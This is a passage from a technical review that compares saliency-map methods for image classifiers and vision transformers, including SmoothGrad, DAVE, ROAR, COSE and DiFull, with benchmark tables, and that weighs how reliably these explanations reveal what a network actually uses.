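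One would also expect the frequency to barely change if the fine structure comes mostly from the patch templates, which noise cannot remove. The measurements are compatible with this explanation but do not test it. The theorem does not help much either, because it covers only the finest detail and much of the patch grid is coarser. Transformers also do not follow the theory closely. A ViT-B/16 trained on Imagenette with ReLU had a slightly lower expected frequency (0.239) than one with the smoother GELU (0.248), and SmoothGrad changed neither value. The theory predicts a higher frequency with ReLU.

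### When smoothing makes a map more faithful

Yeh and colleagues reach a more favourable result because they do not treat the plain gradient as the truth. They ask how well a map predicts what happens to the score when the image changes substantially. If I is a random change and e(x) is the map, then

infidelity = average of (I·e(x) − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

The product I·e(x) is the predicted change in the score, calculated by multiplying the change at each pixel by the pixel's value in the map and adding up the results. The true change is f(x) − f(x − I). Sensitivity is defined as the largest change in the map when the image moves by at most a small distance.

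Low sensitivity alone is a worthless goal, as the fixed blob showed, but Subhash and colleagues note that robustness and faithfulness need not always conflict.

A toy score by Yeh and colleagues shows how smoothing can improve both faithfulness and stability. The plane of its two inputs, a and b, is divided into diagonal strips. The score depends only on a in every other strip and only on b in the strips between. At a = 20 and b = 11.9 the plain gradient is (1, 0), so b appears irrelevant. Raising b to 12.1 changes the gradient to (0, 1). Averaging the gradient over a very large neighbourhood gives about (0.5, 0.5) everywhere.

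| Change in b, from 11.9 | True change in score | Plain gradient predicts | SmoothGrad predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| +4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The plain gradient is right about the tiny change and completely wrong about the large one.

Their theorems describe when this happens in general. The sensitivity of a smoothed map is never higher than the average sensitivity of the original maps in the neighbourhood. For infidelity, the corresponding upper bound is the average infidelity in the neighbourhood multiplied by

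C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁)

C₁ is small when the score's response to the changes I varies little across the neighbourhood relative to the errors of the map. C₂ is at most 1, and is small when the errors of neighbouring maps have opposite signs and cancel. If C₂ = 0.5, the factor is 0.625 when C₁ = 0.01, so smoothing must help, but 1.25 when C₁ = 0.09, so the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement. The stated condition is that C₁ is at most 1/√2, about 0.71, but the denominator is positive only for C₁ below 0.25, so the result applies less widely than that condition suggests.

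The experiments mostly agree with the theory. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, smoothing lowered the sensitivity of the plain gradient from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. For input times gradient on ImageNet, sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59, but infidelity only from 0.25 to 0.24. On CIFAR-10, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94, while sensitivity stayed at 1.15. These are averages over 50 images. Yeh and colleagues first rescaled each map by the best single factor, so infidelity depends on the map's pattern and not its overall size.

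They also varied the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0. Sensitivity fell as the radius grew, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose, so the least sensitive maps were not the most faithful.

### The best slope depends on the size of the change

The results look contradictory because the word "faithful" refers to different changes. Yeh and colleagues derive the map with the lowest possible infidelity for a given kind of change. If the changes are vanishingly small steps in single pixels, it is the plain gradient. If they are normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, independent at every pixel, their formula reduces to

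best map = average of I·[f(x) − f(x − I)] / σ² = average of ∇f(x − I)

The second step applies Stein's lemma, a standard fact about normally distributed noise that Ye and Farnia use in their proofs. The last expression is SmoothGrad with noise level σ.

SmoothGrad is therefore both the gradient of a different classifier and the best linear prediction of how the original classifier responds to noise of size σ. As σ grows, the best slope for changes of that size moves away from the slope for tiny changes, and this shift is the loss of fidelity in Ye and Farnia's experiments. The MNIST curve is also consistent with this explanation, since infidelity should be lowest when the smoothing roughly matches the test changes. The match is only approximate because those changes lead from the digit to a noisy blank image and are not centred on the digit.

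Disagreement remains about what a saliency map is for. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which people audited models better with faithful explanations but answered "what if" questions better with robust ones. An auditor who suspects that a network reacts to a faint watermark is asking about small changes to the image, while someone who wants to know whether the network would still detect a tumour on a much darker scan is asking about a large one.

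The best linear prediction can also be poor. For the oscillating pixel with a = 126, noise with σ = 26 typically moves the score by about 7, and SmoothGrad's slope of 0.034 accounts for less than 2% of the mean squared change. No single slope would do better, but a reader would naturally take the low value to mean that the pixel hardly matters.

The formula implies that any map other than SmoothGrad has a higher infidelity under this noise, by exactly σ² times its squared distance from SmoothGrad. Removing the patch grid from a SmoothGrad map therefore increases its infidelity. When every pixel changes independently, pixels at heavily weighted positions in a patch affect the score more, so the grid improves the prediction of the change in score.

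The case for removing the grid requires a different kind of change, such as all the pixels of a patch brightening together, for which flattening the grid does not reduce faithfulness. Changes to whole objects or large regions are often closer to this than to independent noise, so the standard can favour either map, depending on which kind of change the question concerns.

Shift averaging goes further than flattening each patch, and Stein's lemma does not justify it. In the example with one decisive pixel, changing any of the 2,024 pixels around it by any amount has no effect on the original score. The shift-averaged map correctly predicts the effect of changing the entire 45 by 45 square equally, but many important features in an image are smaller. If the decisive pixel lies in a lesion of 20 by 20 pixels and the whole lesion becomes darker by one level, the score falls by 1, while the map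 predicts a fall of 0.2.

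## Benchmark comparisons on natural images

Nobody knows the correct saliency map for a photograph, so benchmarks measure how well a map matches the labelled object, how stable it is, and how the class score changes when pixels are removed.

### Four photographs in one picture

Wróbel and colleagues tested DAVE on four ordinary transformers with 16-pixel patches and 224-pixel inputs: ViT-B/16, DeiT-B/16, DeiT-III-B/16 and a network trained with DINO, a method that needs no labels. Because the DINO network has no classifier, they froze it and trained a linear one on top.

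Their main test arranges four ImageNet photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid. They built 500 of these grids from photographs that are classified correctly with high confidence. For each of the four classes, the software computes a saliency map of the whole grid and measures what share of the map's positive values falls in the quarter showing that class. The grid score is the average share. (The main text of the paper describes the test as checking where the highest pixel falls, but the appendix gives the formula for shares.)

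The competing methods include three made for transformers. AttnLRP passes relevance backwards through the layers, with special rules for attention. Chefer-LRP weights the attention maps by their gradients, and LeGrad adds up gradients with respect to the attention maps. Chefer-LRP and LeGrad produce one value per patch, which Wróbel and colleagues enlarged to full size.

Each cell below gives the grid score, then the share of positive weight inside the object's bounding box, both in per cent.

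| Method | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-B/16 | DeiT-III-B/16 | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 32.67 / 55.33 | 30.25 / 62.72 | 30.01 / 67.32 | 33.28 / 69.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.86 / 58.51 | 36.11 / 64.22 | 31.68 / 68.12 | 36.98 / 72.15 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.27 / 56.02 | 30.18 / 60.78 | 31.48 / 68.10 | 33.13 / 70.93 |
| LeGrad | 47.71 / 80.06 | 42.58 / 77.83 | 34.62 / 77.54 | 28.96 / 82.26 |
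| AttnLRP | 58.40 / 60.75 | 54.63 / 68.16 | 53.84 / 77.65 | 37.49 / 75.98 |
| Chefer-LRP | 54.98 / 80.82 | 55.47 / 79.62 | 52.27 / 81.94 | 49.99 / 81.56 |
| DAVE | 60.19 / 78.60 | 63.52 / 82.23 | 65.76 / 82.43 | 51.33 / 83.38 |

DAVE has the highest grid score on all four networks. Its lead over the next best method is 11.92 points on DeiT-III-B/16, but less than two points on ViT-B/16 and DINO.

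A map that is the same for all four classes scores exactly 25%, because its four shares add up to 100%. An edge detector or a fixed blob therefore scores only 25%, and a higher score requires a map that responds to the chosen class. This makes the grid score more informative than most tests of localisation.

Removing a patch grid can raise the score by itself. Suppose half of a map's positive weight comes from a pattern spread evenly over the picture, and 70% of the rest lies in the correct quarter. The score is then 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 70% = 47.5%. Removing the pattern raises the score to 70%, although the rest of the map is unchanged. The map now locates the class better, but the test does not measure whether the network's score depended on the pattern.

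The test also misses errors inside a quarter. At an input size of 224 pixels, each photograph is 112 pixels wide. Suppose a single pixel in the middle of a quarter decides the score. The plain gradient and an average over shifts of up to 22 pixels would both get 100% on the test, even though the average spreads the weight over 2,025 pixels.

Conversely, a faithful map can lose points. Attention spans the whole picture, so a network may use something in the neighbouring photographs when it scores a class. A faithful map then puts weight in quarters that count as wrong.

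### Boxes around the object

On the bounding-box measure, DAVE came first on three of the four networks. On ViT-B/16 it scored 78.60, behind Chefer-LRP with 80.82 and LeGrad with 80.06.

These percentages overstate how well the maps locate objects, because ImageNet's bounding boxes are large. In the 1,000-photograph benchmark of Nishankar and colleagues, the boxes covered 59% of the picture on average, so a map that spread its saliency evenly would score about 59%. If the boxes in DAVE's evaluation are a similar size, input times gradient and SmoothGrad did no better on ViT-B/16 than an even map.

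On DINO, LeGrad had the second-best box score, 82.26, but its grid score was 28.96, close to the 25% that a map ignoring the class would get. A method can therefore find the object in a photograph and still barely separate the evidence for one class from the evidence for another.

Wróbel and colleagues also tested two B-cos transformers. These networks have a built-in explanation, which multiplies the image by the effective weights the network applied to it. One cuts the image into patches directly, and the other first processes it with a few convolutional layers, called a convolutional stem.

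| Method | Patches only (grid / box) | With convolutional stem (grid / box) |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 55.71 / 65.29 | 55.38 / 66.72 |
| SmoothGrad | 60.27 / 68.16 | 61.30 / 69.59 |
| Built-in explanation | 79.67 / 69.41 | 87.66 / 75.61 |
| DAVE | 84.00 / 78.55 | 88.43 / 79.63 |

The last two rows come closest in the paper to testing averaging separately, because the built-in explanation already resembles DAVE's modified gradient before averaging. On this reading, averaging added 4.33 points to the grid score of the network that uses patches only, but just 0.77 points to that of the network with the stem. This difference would fit with averaging mainly removing patterns caused by the patch embedding. But the two networks differ in other ways, and the stem network's score of 87.66 left less room for improvement. DAVE also averages over noise and transformations together, so the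 comparison cannot separate their effects.

### Deleting the unimportant pixels first

Wróbel and colleagues tested faithfulness by deletion. They set pixels to zero, starting with those the map ranked lowest, and recorded the probability of the class as they went. If the map is good, the probability should stay high for a long time. DAVE had the flattest curves on ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16. On DeiT-B/16 and a B-cos network, they describe its curves as "among the flattest". They published the curves without the areas under them or other numbers, so readers cannot tell how large the advantage is or how much it varies between photographs.

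The result of this test depends on what the network uses. For the classifier that reads a white tag in the corner, a map showing the outline of the horse would cause the test to delete the tag early, and the score would fall at once. But the test is more informative about the bottom of the ranking than the top. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a pixel perturbation test emphasises finding unimportant regions. If a network recognises a bird by its beak alone, a map of the whole bird still does well as long as the test deletes only background.

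Smooth maps have another advantage here. If a grainy map scatters the first half of the deletions randomly across the image, almost none of the 196 patches stay intact. A smooth map that deletes the background first can leave about half of them intact. Part of DAVE's advantage could therefore come from the shape of the deleted area, whether or not its ranking is more faithful.

### No numbers for the separate steps

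DAVE changes the gradient, averages over transformations and averages over noise. Wróbel and colleagues show the effect of the separate steps only in pictures, and give no table of scores with one of the steps left out.

The 34-point lead over SmoothGrad on DeiT-III-B/16 therefore does not measure the effect of transformation averaging. AttnLRP, which does not average over altered images, is already 22 points ahead of SmoothGrad on the same network. *Playing the Network Backward* also found that holding attention fixed improves localisation in its own method. A fair test would average the plain gradient over the same 50 transformations and separately compute the modified gradient without averaging.

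Wróbel and colleagues also never measure the patch grid itself, although removing it is one of DAVE's main purposes, and their evidence that it is removed consists of pictures. A simple measure would be to cut each map into its 196 patches and average them into one. This averaging would largely cancel content that differs between patches, especially over many photographs, and leave the repeated texture. Comparing the texture's amplitude before and after transformation averaging would show how much of the grid had been removed.

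The paper also gives no score for stability. It compares maps of a photograph with maps of a copy rotated by 5° and shifted 20 pixels horizontally and 8 vertically. DAVE's maps look more consistent than those of AttnLRP and LeGrad, but all these changes lie within the range over which DAVE averages, so its design favours this result. In a talk, Wróbel and colleagues show a harder case, with a rotation of 40° and shifts of 50 and 30 pixels, again without a score. They also list a human study, which reviewers had asked for, as future work.

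The comparison is also uneven because Wróbel and colleagues chose DAVE's number of copies and type of noise by experiment but generally ran the other methods with default settings.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues has the advantage that they were not promoting their own method. It compares 13 saliency methods on the same 1,000 photographs, using one convolutional network, ResNet-50, and seven newer networks with attention. It includes SmoothGrad and VarGrad, but not DAVE or any other form of transformation averaging.

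Before scoring a map, Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value at each pixel and rescaled the map to run from 0 to 1. The next table shows how the scores changed from the plain gradient to SmoothGrad. "Peak in box" is the share of photographs in which the map's highest-valued pixel fell inside the bounding box, and "weight on object" is the share of the map's weight inside the object's exact outline.

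| Network | Peak in box | Weight on object | Sensitivity (lower is steadier) | Faithfulness Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 → 0.97 | 0.44 → 0.46 | 0.770 → 0.242 | 0.138 → 0.107 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.65 → 0.85 | 0.30 → 0.40 | 2.692 → 0.699 | −0.050 → −0.034 |
| Swin-B | 0.62 → 0.79 | 0.29 → 0.37 | 1.240 → 0.638 | 0.159 → 0.030 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.62 → 0.92 | 0.32 → 0.43 | 0.892 → 0.254 | 0.228 → −0.269 |
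| MaxViT-S | 0.58 → 0.70 | 0.28 → 0.38 | 1.123 → 0.500 | 0.307 → −0.328 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.90 → 0.92 | 0.46 → 0.44 | 0.804 → 0.275 | 0.044 → −0.037 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.86 → 0.92 | 0.43 → 0.43 | 0.787 → 0.270 | 0.114 → 0.132 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.66 → 0.92 | 0.38 → 0.45 | 0.930 → 0.299 | 0.156 → 0.085 |

SmoothGrad moved the peak into the box more often and lowered the sensitivity on every network. Its effect on the weight inside the outline was less uniform. On ViT-B/16 this share rose by ten points, from 0.30 to 0.40, but on ResNet-50 by only two, and on MobileViT-v2 it fell. Even the improved map of ViT-B/16 puts 60% of its weight off the object. (An even map would put 82% there.)

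The position of a map's peak is a weaker measure of localisation than the share of its weight on the object. On Swin-B, the share of photographs in which Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the box rounds to 1.00, but only 51% of its weight lay on the object. No method that Nishankar and colleagues scored on the exact outlines put more than 60% of its weight on the object, whatever the network.

VarGrad, which takes the variance over the noisy copies instead of the average, loses the gain in stability. On ViT-B/16, it matched SmoothGrad's weight on the object (0.40), but its sensitivity was 16.413. On Swin-B, its sensitivity was 73.493, which Nishankar and colleagues attribute to a few photographs with extreme gradient variance. Averaging over noisy copies also has a built-in advantage on the sensitivity measure, because the averaged maps change little when an image receives a little more noise.

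A method's rank on one network is a poor predictor of its rank on another. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods on each network and found an average correlation of 0.35 between the rankings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17.

### Weak evidence on faithfulness

Faithfulness Correlation, one of the benchmark's two measures of faithfulness, correlates the saliency of hidden pixels with the resulting change in the model's output. Its scores were too scattered to rank the methods. Nishankar and colleagues hid only 20 random sets of 224 pixels per photograph, each covering less than half a per cent of the picture.

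With so few sets, chance alone would give the correlations for single photographs a standard deviation of about 1/√19 = 0.229, which accounts for nearly all of the observed spread. An average over 1,000 photographs should be accurate to about 0.007, so the highest average, 0.085, is probably not all chance. But no method did consistently well across the networks. A Friedman test, which checks whether methods keep similar ranks across networks, gave p = 0.57.

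The Faithfulness Estimate hides pixels 448 at a time and compares their map values with the change in output. A negative score means that pixels with higher map values tended to affect the output less. SmoothGrad scored lower than the plain gradient on six of the eight networks, with the largest falls on PVT-v2 (from 0.228 to −0.269) and MaxViT-S (from 0.307 to −0.328). On PVT-v2, SmoothGrad also raised the share of peaks inside the object's box from 0.62 to 0.92, so the better fit to the object did not indicate greater faithfulness by this measure.

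These falls suggest that averaging may damage the maps, but they do not prove it. For the Faithfulness Estimate, the Friedman test gave p = 0.011, or 0.055 after correction for testing five measures, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Nishankar and colleagues call the result inconclusive and suspect that eight networks are too few. The test also compares eleven methods together, rather than SmoothGrad directly with the plain gradient. If averaging had no effect, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur 29% of the time. On ViT-B/16, both values are close to zero, so the measure gives little information about the network with the best-documented patch grid.

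The evidence on localisation is stronger. The Friedman test on whether the saliency peak fell inside the box gave p = 0.0007 after correction. SmoothGrad had the best average rank, and its lead over both the plain gradient and input times gradient was significant in the follow-up comparison.

### Removing pixels and retraining the network

In a deletion test without retraining, a network can fail because it has never seen pictures with pixels removed, even if most of the information is still there. Hooker and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 with ResNet-50, a convolutional network. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%.

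Their test, RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR, therefore works as follows:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and repeat this five times.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

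Hooker and colleagues first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which puts the useless features first. Without retraining, the error grew quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, the error did not change until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones were left to remove.

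On photographs, the plain gradient did worse than a random ranking, and SmoothGrad with 15 copies did worse still. Removing the highest-ranked 90% of pixels in Food-101, a dataset of food photographs, left accuracy at 68.37% for a random ranking, 78.36% for the plain gradient and 83.14% for SmoothGrad. A network trained on the intact pictures reached 84.54%, so removing the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest had hardly any effect. Removing those ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared reduced accuracy to 8.34%, and by VarGrad to 15.69%. The drops on ImageNet were similarly steep, to 11.09% and 10.41% respectively.

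SmoothGrad failed largely because Hooker and colleagues ranked its pixels by signed value, from most positive to most negative, so the last tenth left in the image were the most strongly negative pixels. They also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the highest-ranked pixels and deleting the rest. The table combines the results of both experiments on Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs. The intact network's accuracy on Birdsnap was 66.65%.

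| Ranking | Accuracy with only the top tenth | Accuracy with only the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24% | 38.12% |
| Plain gradient | 57.51% | 56.08% |
| SmoothGrad | 64.64% | 65.02% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 55.32% | 12.40% |
| VarGrad | 55.03% | 9.23% |

The tenth of pixels at either end of SmoothGrad's ranking is nearly enough to identify the bird, and works much better than a random tenth. Averaging concentrated useful pixels at both the most positive and the most negative values, but the test ranks the most negative pixels as least important. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad have no negative values, so their useful pixels all end up at the top. Hooker and colleagues recognised that the size of a derivative may matter more than its sign. But squaring the plain gradient without averaging made it only slightly better than random, so removing the sign does not explain the whole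 gain.

### What retraining rewards

Reviewers of the paper by Hooker and colleagues raised the more fundamental objection that the test trains new networks, so it does not check whether a map is faithful to the original network. For the classifier with the white tag, the plain gradient correctly marks the tag. Once the tag is removed, a new network learns to recognise the horse and its accuracy stays high, so the test gives a faithful map a bad score.

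The reviewers also suspected that the test favours coarse maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, later found strong evidence for this. They compared two ways of deleting pixels without using the network, removing either scattered pixels at random or a single random rectangle. On a set of bird photographs, accuracy after the loss of half the pixels was 71.0% with scattered deletions and 28.2% with the rectangle. After the loss of 90%, it was 62.0% and 5.3%. Much about a scattered missing pixel can be inferred from its surviving neighbours, but a rectangle can remove the whole bird, leaving nothing in the picture to replace it.

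Song and colleagues then blurred existing saliency maps slightly and repeated the test. The blur improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a variant of the test intended to reduce such biases. Blurring a map does not involve the network, so it cannot add information about what the network used. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information (2021)* reports the same effect for its own method, which matched Grad-CAM in the retraining test only after its maps were smoothed.

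A two-pixel example by Song and colleagues shows how a map can score better while losing all information about the network. The label depends only on pixel 1. The original map marks whichever pixel the network treats as important, which is pixel 1 for some networks and pixel 2 for others. A processing step then makes every map mark pixel 1. The new map is the same for every network, but it scores better than the original because deleting the pixel it marks always removes the informative one.

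Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods deleted more scattered pixels. Some of these two methods' success may therefore come from the shape of the deleted area. There is also a bias in the other direction, since *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* points out that a new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels, for example by recognising a bird from a bird-shaped hole.

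All of these retraining results come from convolutional networks, and none involve transformation averaging. In the same test on a vision transformer, DAVE's smooth maps would probably have an advantage from the start. Blurring the competing maps to the same degree would make the comparison fairer.

### Three treatments of the minus sign

SmoothGrad clearly improves localisation in the benchmark of Nishankar and colleagues, but hardly changes it in the tests of Wróbel and colleagues. On the four ordinary transformers that Wróbel and colleagues tested, SmoothGrad's grid score ranges from 0.15 points below that of input times gradient to 1.60 above it, and its box score from 1.94 below to 0.95 above. Wróbel and colleagues did not test the plain gradient, but this difference in baseline cannot explain much of the disagreement. On ViT-B/16, Nishankar and colleagues found almost the same weight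 on the object for the plain gradient (0.30) and input times gradient (0.31).

The treatment of negative values is a more likely cause. Nishankar and colleagues used absolute values, while Wróbel and colleagues set negative values to zero. For example, an averaged gradient map might have three pixels on a dark ball and four in the background. Making the ball brighter mostly lowers the score, so the ball's pixels have values of −3, −3 and 2, and each background pixel has 0.5.

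| Treatment | Result for the ball |
|---|---|
| Absolute values | 8 of 10 units of weight, or 80% |
| Positive values only | 2 of 4 units, or 50% |
| Ranking with signs, as in ROAR | The two pixels with −3 come last |

In a grainy plain gradient, positive and negative values are mixed everywhere, so dropping the negative ones removes similar proportions from the object and the background. Averaging cancels much of the grain and leaves more consistent signs on the object. A scoring rule that ignores negative values can then discard the part that averaging made clearer. This would explain why SmoothGrad does well with absolute values, gains little with positive values only, and fails under a signed ranking. This is still a hypothesis, because none of the three studies scored the same transformer maps under more than one rule.

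Multiplying by the image can change the outcome again. After standard preprocessing, pixels darker than average have negative values, so a negative derivative on a dark ball becomes a positive product and is kept. DAVE includes this multiplication, but Wróbel and colleagues do not state whether they also applied it to SmoothGrad. If they did not, SmoothGrad was at a disadvantage unrelated to noise averaging.

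The SmoothGrad noise may also differ, as neither paper gives the noise level or the number of copies. Nishankar and colleagues used Captum, whose default is 5 copies, far fewer than the 50 that DAVE averages. DAVE's better results with mixed noise levels suggest that the choice of noise can matter. The two groups also took their pretrained networks from different sources, so "ViT-B/16" may not mean the same weights in both papers.

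DAVE's margin over SmoothGrad in the grid test combines the effects of a different gradient, different averaging and possibly a scoring rule that suits one method better. Rescoring one set of SmoothGrad maps with absolute values and with positive values only would show how much the sign matters, without requiring new maps.

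## Tests in which the right answer is known

Experimenters can partly make up for the lack of a known right answer by building or altering a network so that they know something about which pixels it uses. Some of these tests establish only that a map should change, and others only that certain regions cannot matter. The most direct tests plant a cue in the images and train the network to depend on it.

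### Scrambling the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers. The randomised network recognises nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned. The researchers randomised the layers in stages, from the output back towards the input (17 stages for Inception v3), and compared the map at each stage with the original. In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared the maps with those of normally trained networks.

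The plain gradient passed the test of randomising the network's weights, and SmoothGrad's maps also changed substantially. Guided Backprop, which discards negative derivatives on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map even when all the weights were random.

SmoothGrad passes the weight-randomisation test, but the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that as the weights become random, its map of a bird turns into noisy outlines of the bird, not into pure noise. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* explains such outlines using a network with a single layer of 3 by 3 filters. The derivative at a pixel depends on which of the surrounding units are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, whatever the filter weights are. Averaging over noise probably makes the outlines clearer by removing the grain around them. A bird-shaped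 SmoothGrad map is therefore weak evidence that the network recognised a bird.

Input times gradient did worse. The bird stayed visible in its maps long after the upper layers had been randomised, although the signs of the values were scrambled almost at once. DAVE also multiplies by the image at the end, so its final map might show a clear bird even for a network that has learned nothing. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left this multiplication out of Integrated Gradients, and the maps then changed when the weights were randomised, with or without SmoothGrad. A test of DAVE should likewise use the array from before the final multiplication.

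There is little evidence from transformers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed greatly when the weights were randomised, but these are patch-level maps built into a special network, and they were not averaged.

A map can also pass this test without singling out the pixel that matters. In the example with one decisive pixel, shift averaging spread the saliency over 2,025 positions, but the map would still pass because different model weights would give a different map.

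### Consistency against sensitivity

Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, considered random weights too artificial and used copies of the network saved during training instead. They score a saliency method on two properties:

- Consistency is the similarity of the maps before and after a change to the picture that leaves the predicted class the same. After a shift, flip or rotation, they first move the map back.
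- Sensitivity is the dissimilarity of the maps when the predicted class does change, either because the picture changed or because the network was at a different stage of training.

The COSE score is the harmonic mean of consistency and sensitivity, so a method must do well on both to score highly. A method with a consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.3 gets 0.45, while one with 0.6 on both gets 0.6. The fixed blob, which did so well on stability, has zero sensitivity and therefore a COSE score of zero.

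Daroya and colleagues found that the two properties often conflict. Grad-CAM marks broad areas, which makes it consistent but limits how much its maps can change when the network changes. SmoothGrad marks finer detail but is less stable when the picture changes. Averaged over five datasets, SmoothGrad scored 61% on ViT-B/16 and 54% on ResNet-50, compared with 69% for Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16. The comparison omits the plain gradient, so it doesn't show whether noise averaging helped.

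Daroya and colleagues do not test transformation averaging. It would probably raise consistency, because it uses the same shifts, flips and rotations as their test, but how much it would reduce sensitivity is unknown. They also assume that a map should stay the same whenever the predicted class does. If a network can reach the same answer from different evidence, as Jiao and colleagues argue, a faithful map will change and score worse on the test.

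### Photographs that cannot matter

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) built a test called DiFull, in which part of the right answer is certain. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid, as in DAVE's main benchmark, but passed each one through the convolutional layers separately and gave it its own classifier. The score for the top-left photograph therefore cannot depend on the other three, so any weight a saliency map gives them is an error. They put another photograph of the same class as the top-left one in the bottom-right corner to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class.

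Gradient methods did almost perfectly at the input pixels because the derivative with respect to a disconnected photograph is zero. Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could affect the score.

Rao and colleagues then blurred the finished maps of two convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18. Unlike SmoothGrad and transformation averaging, a blur mixes neighbouring pixels within one map, without running the network again. On VGG11, it greatly improved Integrated Gradients and input times gradient in the ordinary grid test, where all four photographs can influence the score. It also beat SmoothGrad with 15 copies, even at SmoothGrad's best noise level. In DiFull, however, the blur lowered the scores slightly, because weight leaked across the borders between photographs. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*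 (2023) reports the same pattern for the larger VGG19.

So blurring, which uses no information from the network, can raise the kind of score on which DAVE leads while making the map less accurate where the right answer is known. However, in a network built from ReLUs, the products of input and gradient add up to the network's output score, apart from the biases. Summing them over a region lets positive and negative contributions cancel, leaving roughly what the region as a whole contributed. Rao and colleagues suggest this as the reason blurring improves the maps. Blurring did not improve input times gradient on ResNet-18, or on a VGG11 with batch normalisation, a layer that recentres the values inside the network and so scrambles the signs of the contributions.

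DiFull also distinguishes between the kinds of averaging. The outcomes below follow from its design and were not measured, except for the leak from the blur, which Rao and colleagues observed.

| Procedure | Weight on photographs that cannot matter |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | None |
| Noise averaging | None, since the derivative is zero in every copy |
| Blur of the finished map | Some, near the borders |
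| Shift averaging | Some, near the borders |
| Averaging with the mirror image | About half |

Mirroring the grid moves the top-right photograph to the top left, so the top-left classifier receives it. Flipping the saliency map back then places the saliency on that photograph, which had no influence on the original score.

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot measure where the weight falls inside the permitted photograph, so it would not reveal whether an averaged map had spread the weight from a small cue over the whole bird.

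### Planted tags

One way to know what a network relies on is to plant a cue in its training pictures. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to all training pictures of one class. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, with a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50. They then added the cue to pictures of other classes, and counted a network as relying on it if the prediction switched to the cue's class for more than 85% of these pictures. A normal network had to stay below 10% for every cue.

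They then used structural similarity to compare each map with an ideal one that marks only the tag. Structural similarity is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. All the test pictures contained the tag.

| Map | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, network relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Plain gradient, normal network | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
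| SmoothGrad, network relies on the tag | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad, normal network | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

Noise averaging did not hide the tag. For networks that relied on the tag, it changed the maps' similarity to the ideal by at most 0.05, and the rise for dogs could simply reflect a cleaner background. The rows for networks that did not use the tag are more worrying, because their maps resembled the ideal almost as closely, and for dogs their plain gradient maps resembled it more closely than those of networks that did. SmoothGrad widened the gap between the two kinds of network for hands and dogs but nearly closed it for knees, so it did not reliably help to tell them apart.

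All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the experimenters knew to look for it. Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. For a classifier that relied on a planted cue, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not participants had been told about possible cues. A median of 3 is the middle of the scale, which indicates hesitation rather than rejection. No group saw the plain gradient, so we can't tell from this study what the smoothing contributed.

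*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically, using a different measure, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. But no saliency method can mark a cue that is missing from the picture. Bacha and George trained a network to recognise sheep by a planted patch, and it then mistook many sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM maps of those pictures could not show that the missing patch was the cause, and averaging maps over more altered copies of the pictures would not help.

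### Bright marks attract weight anyway

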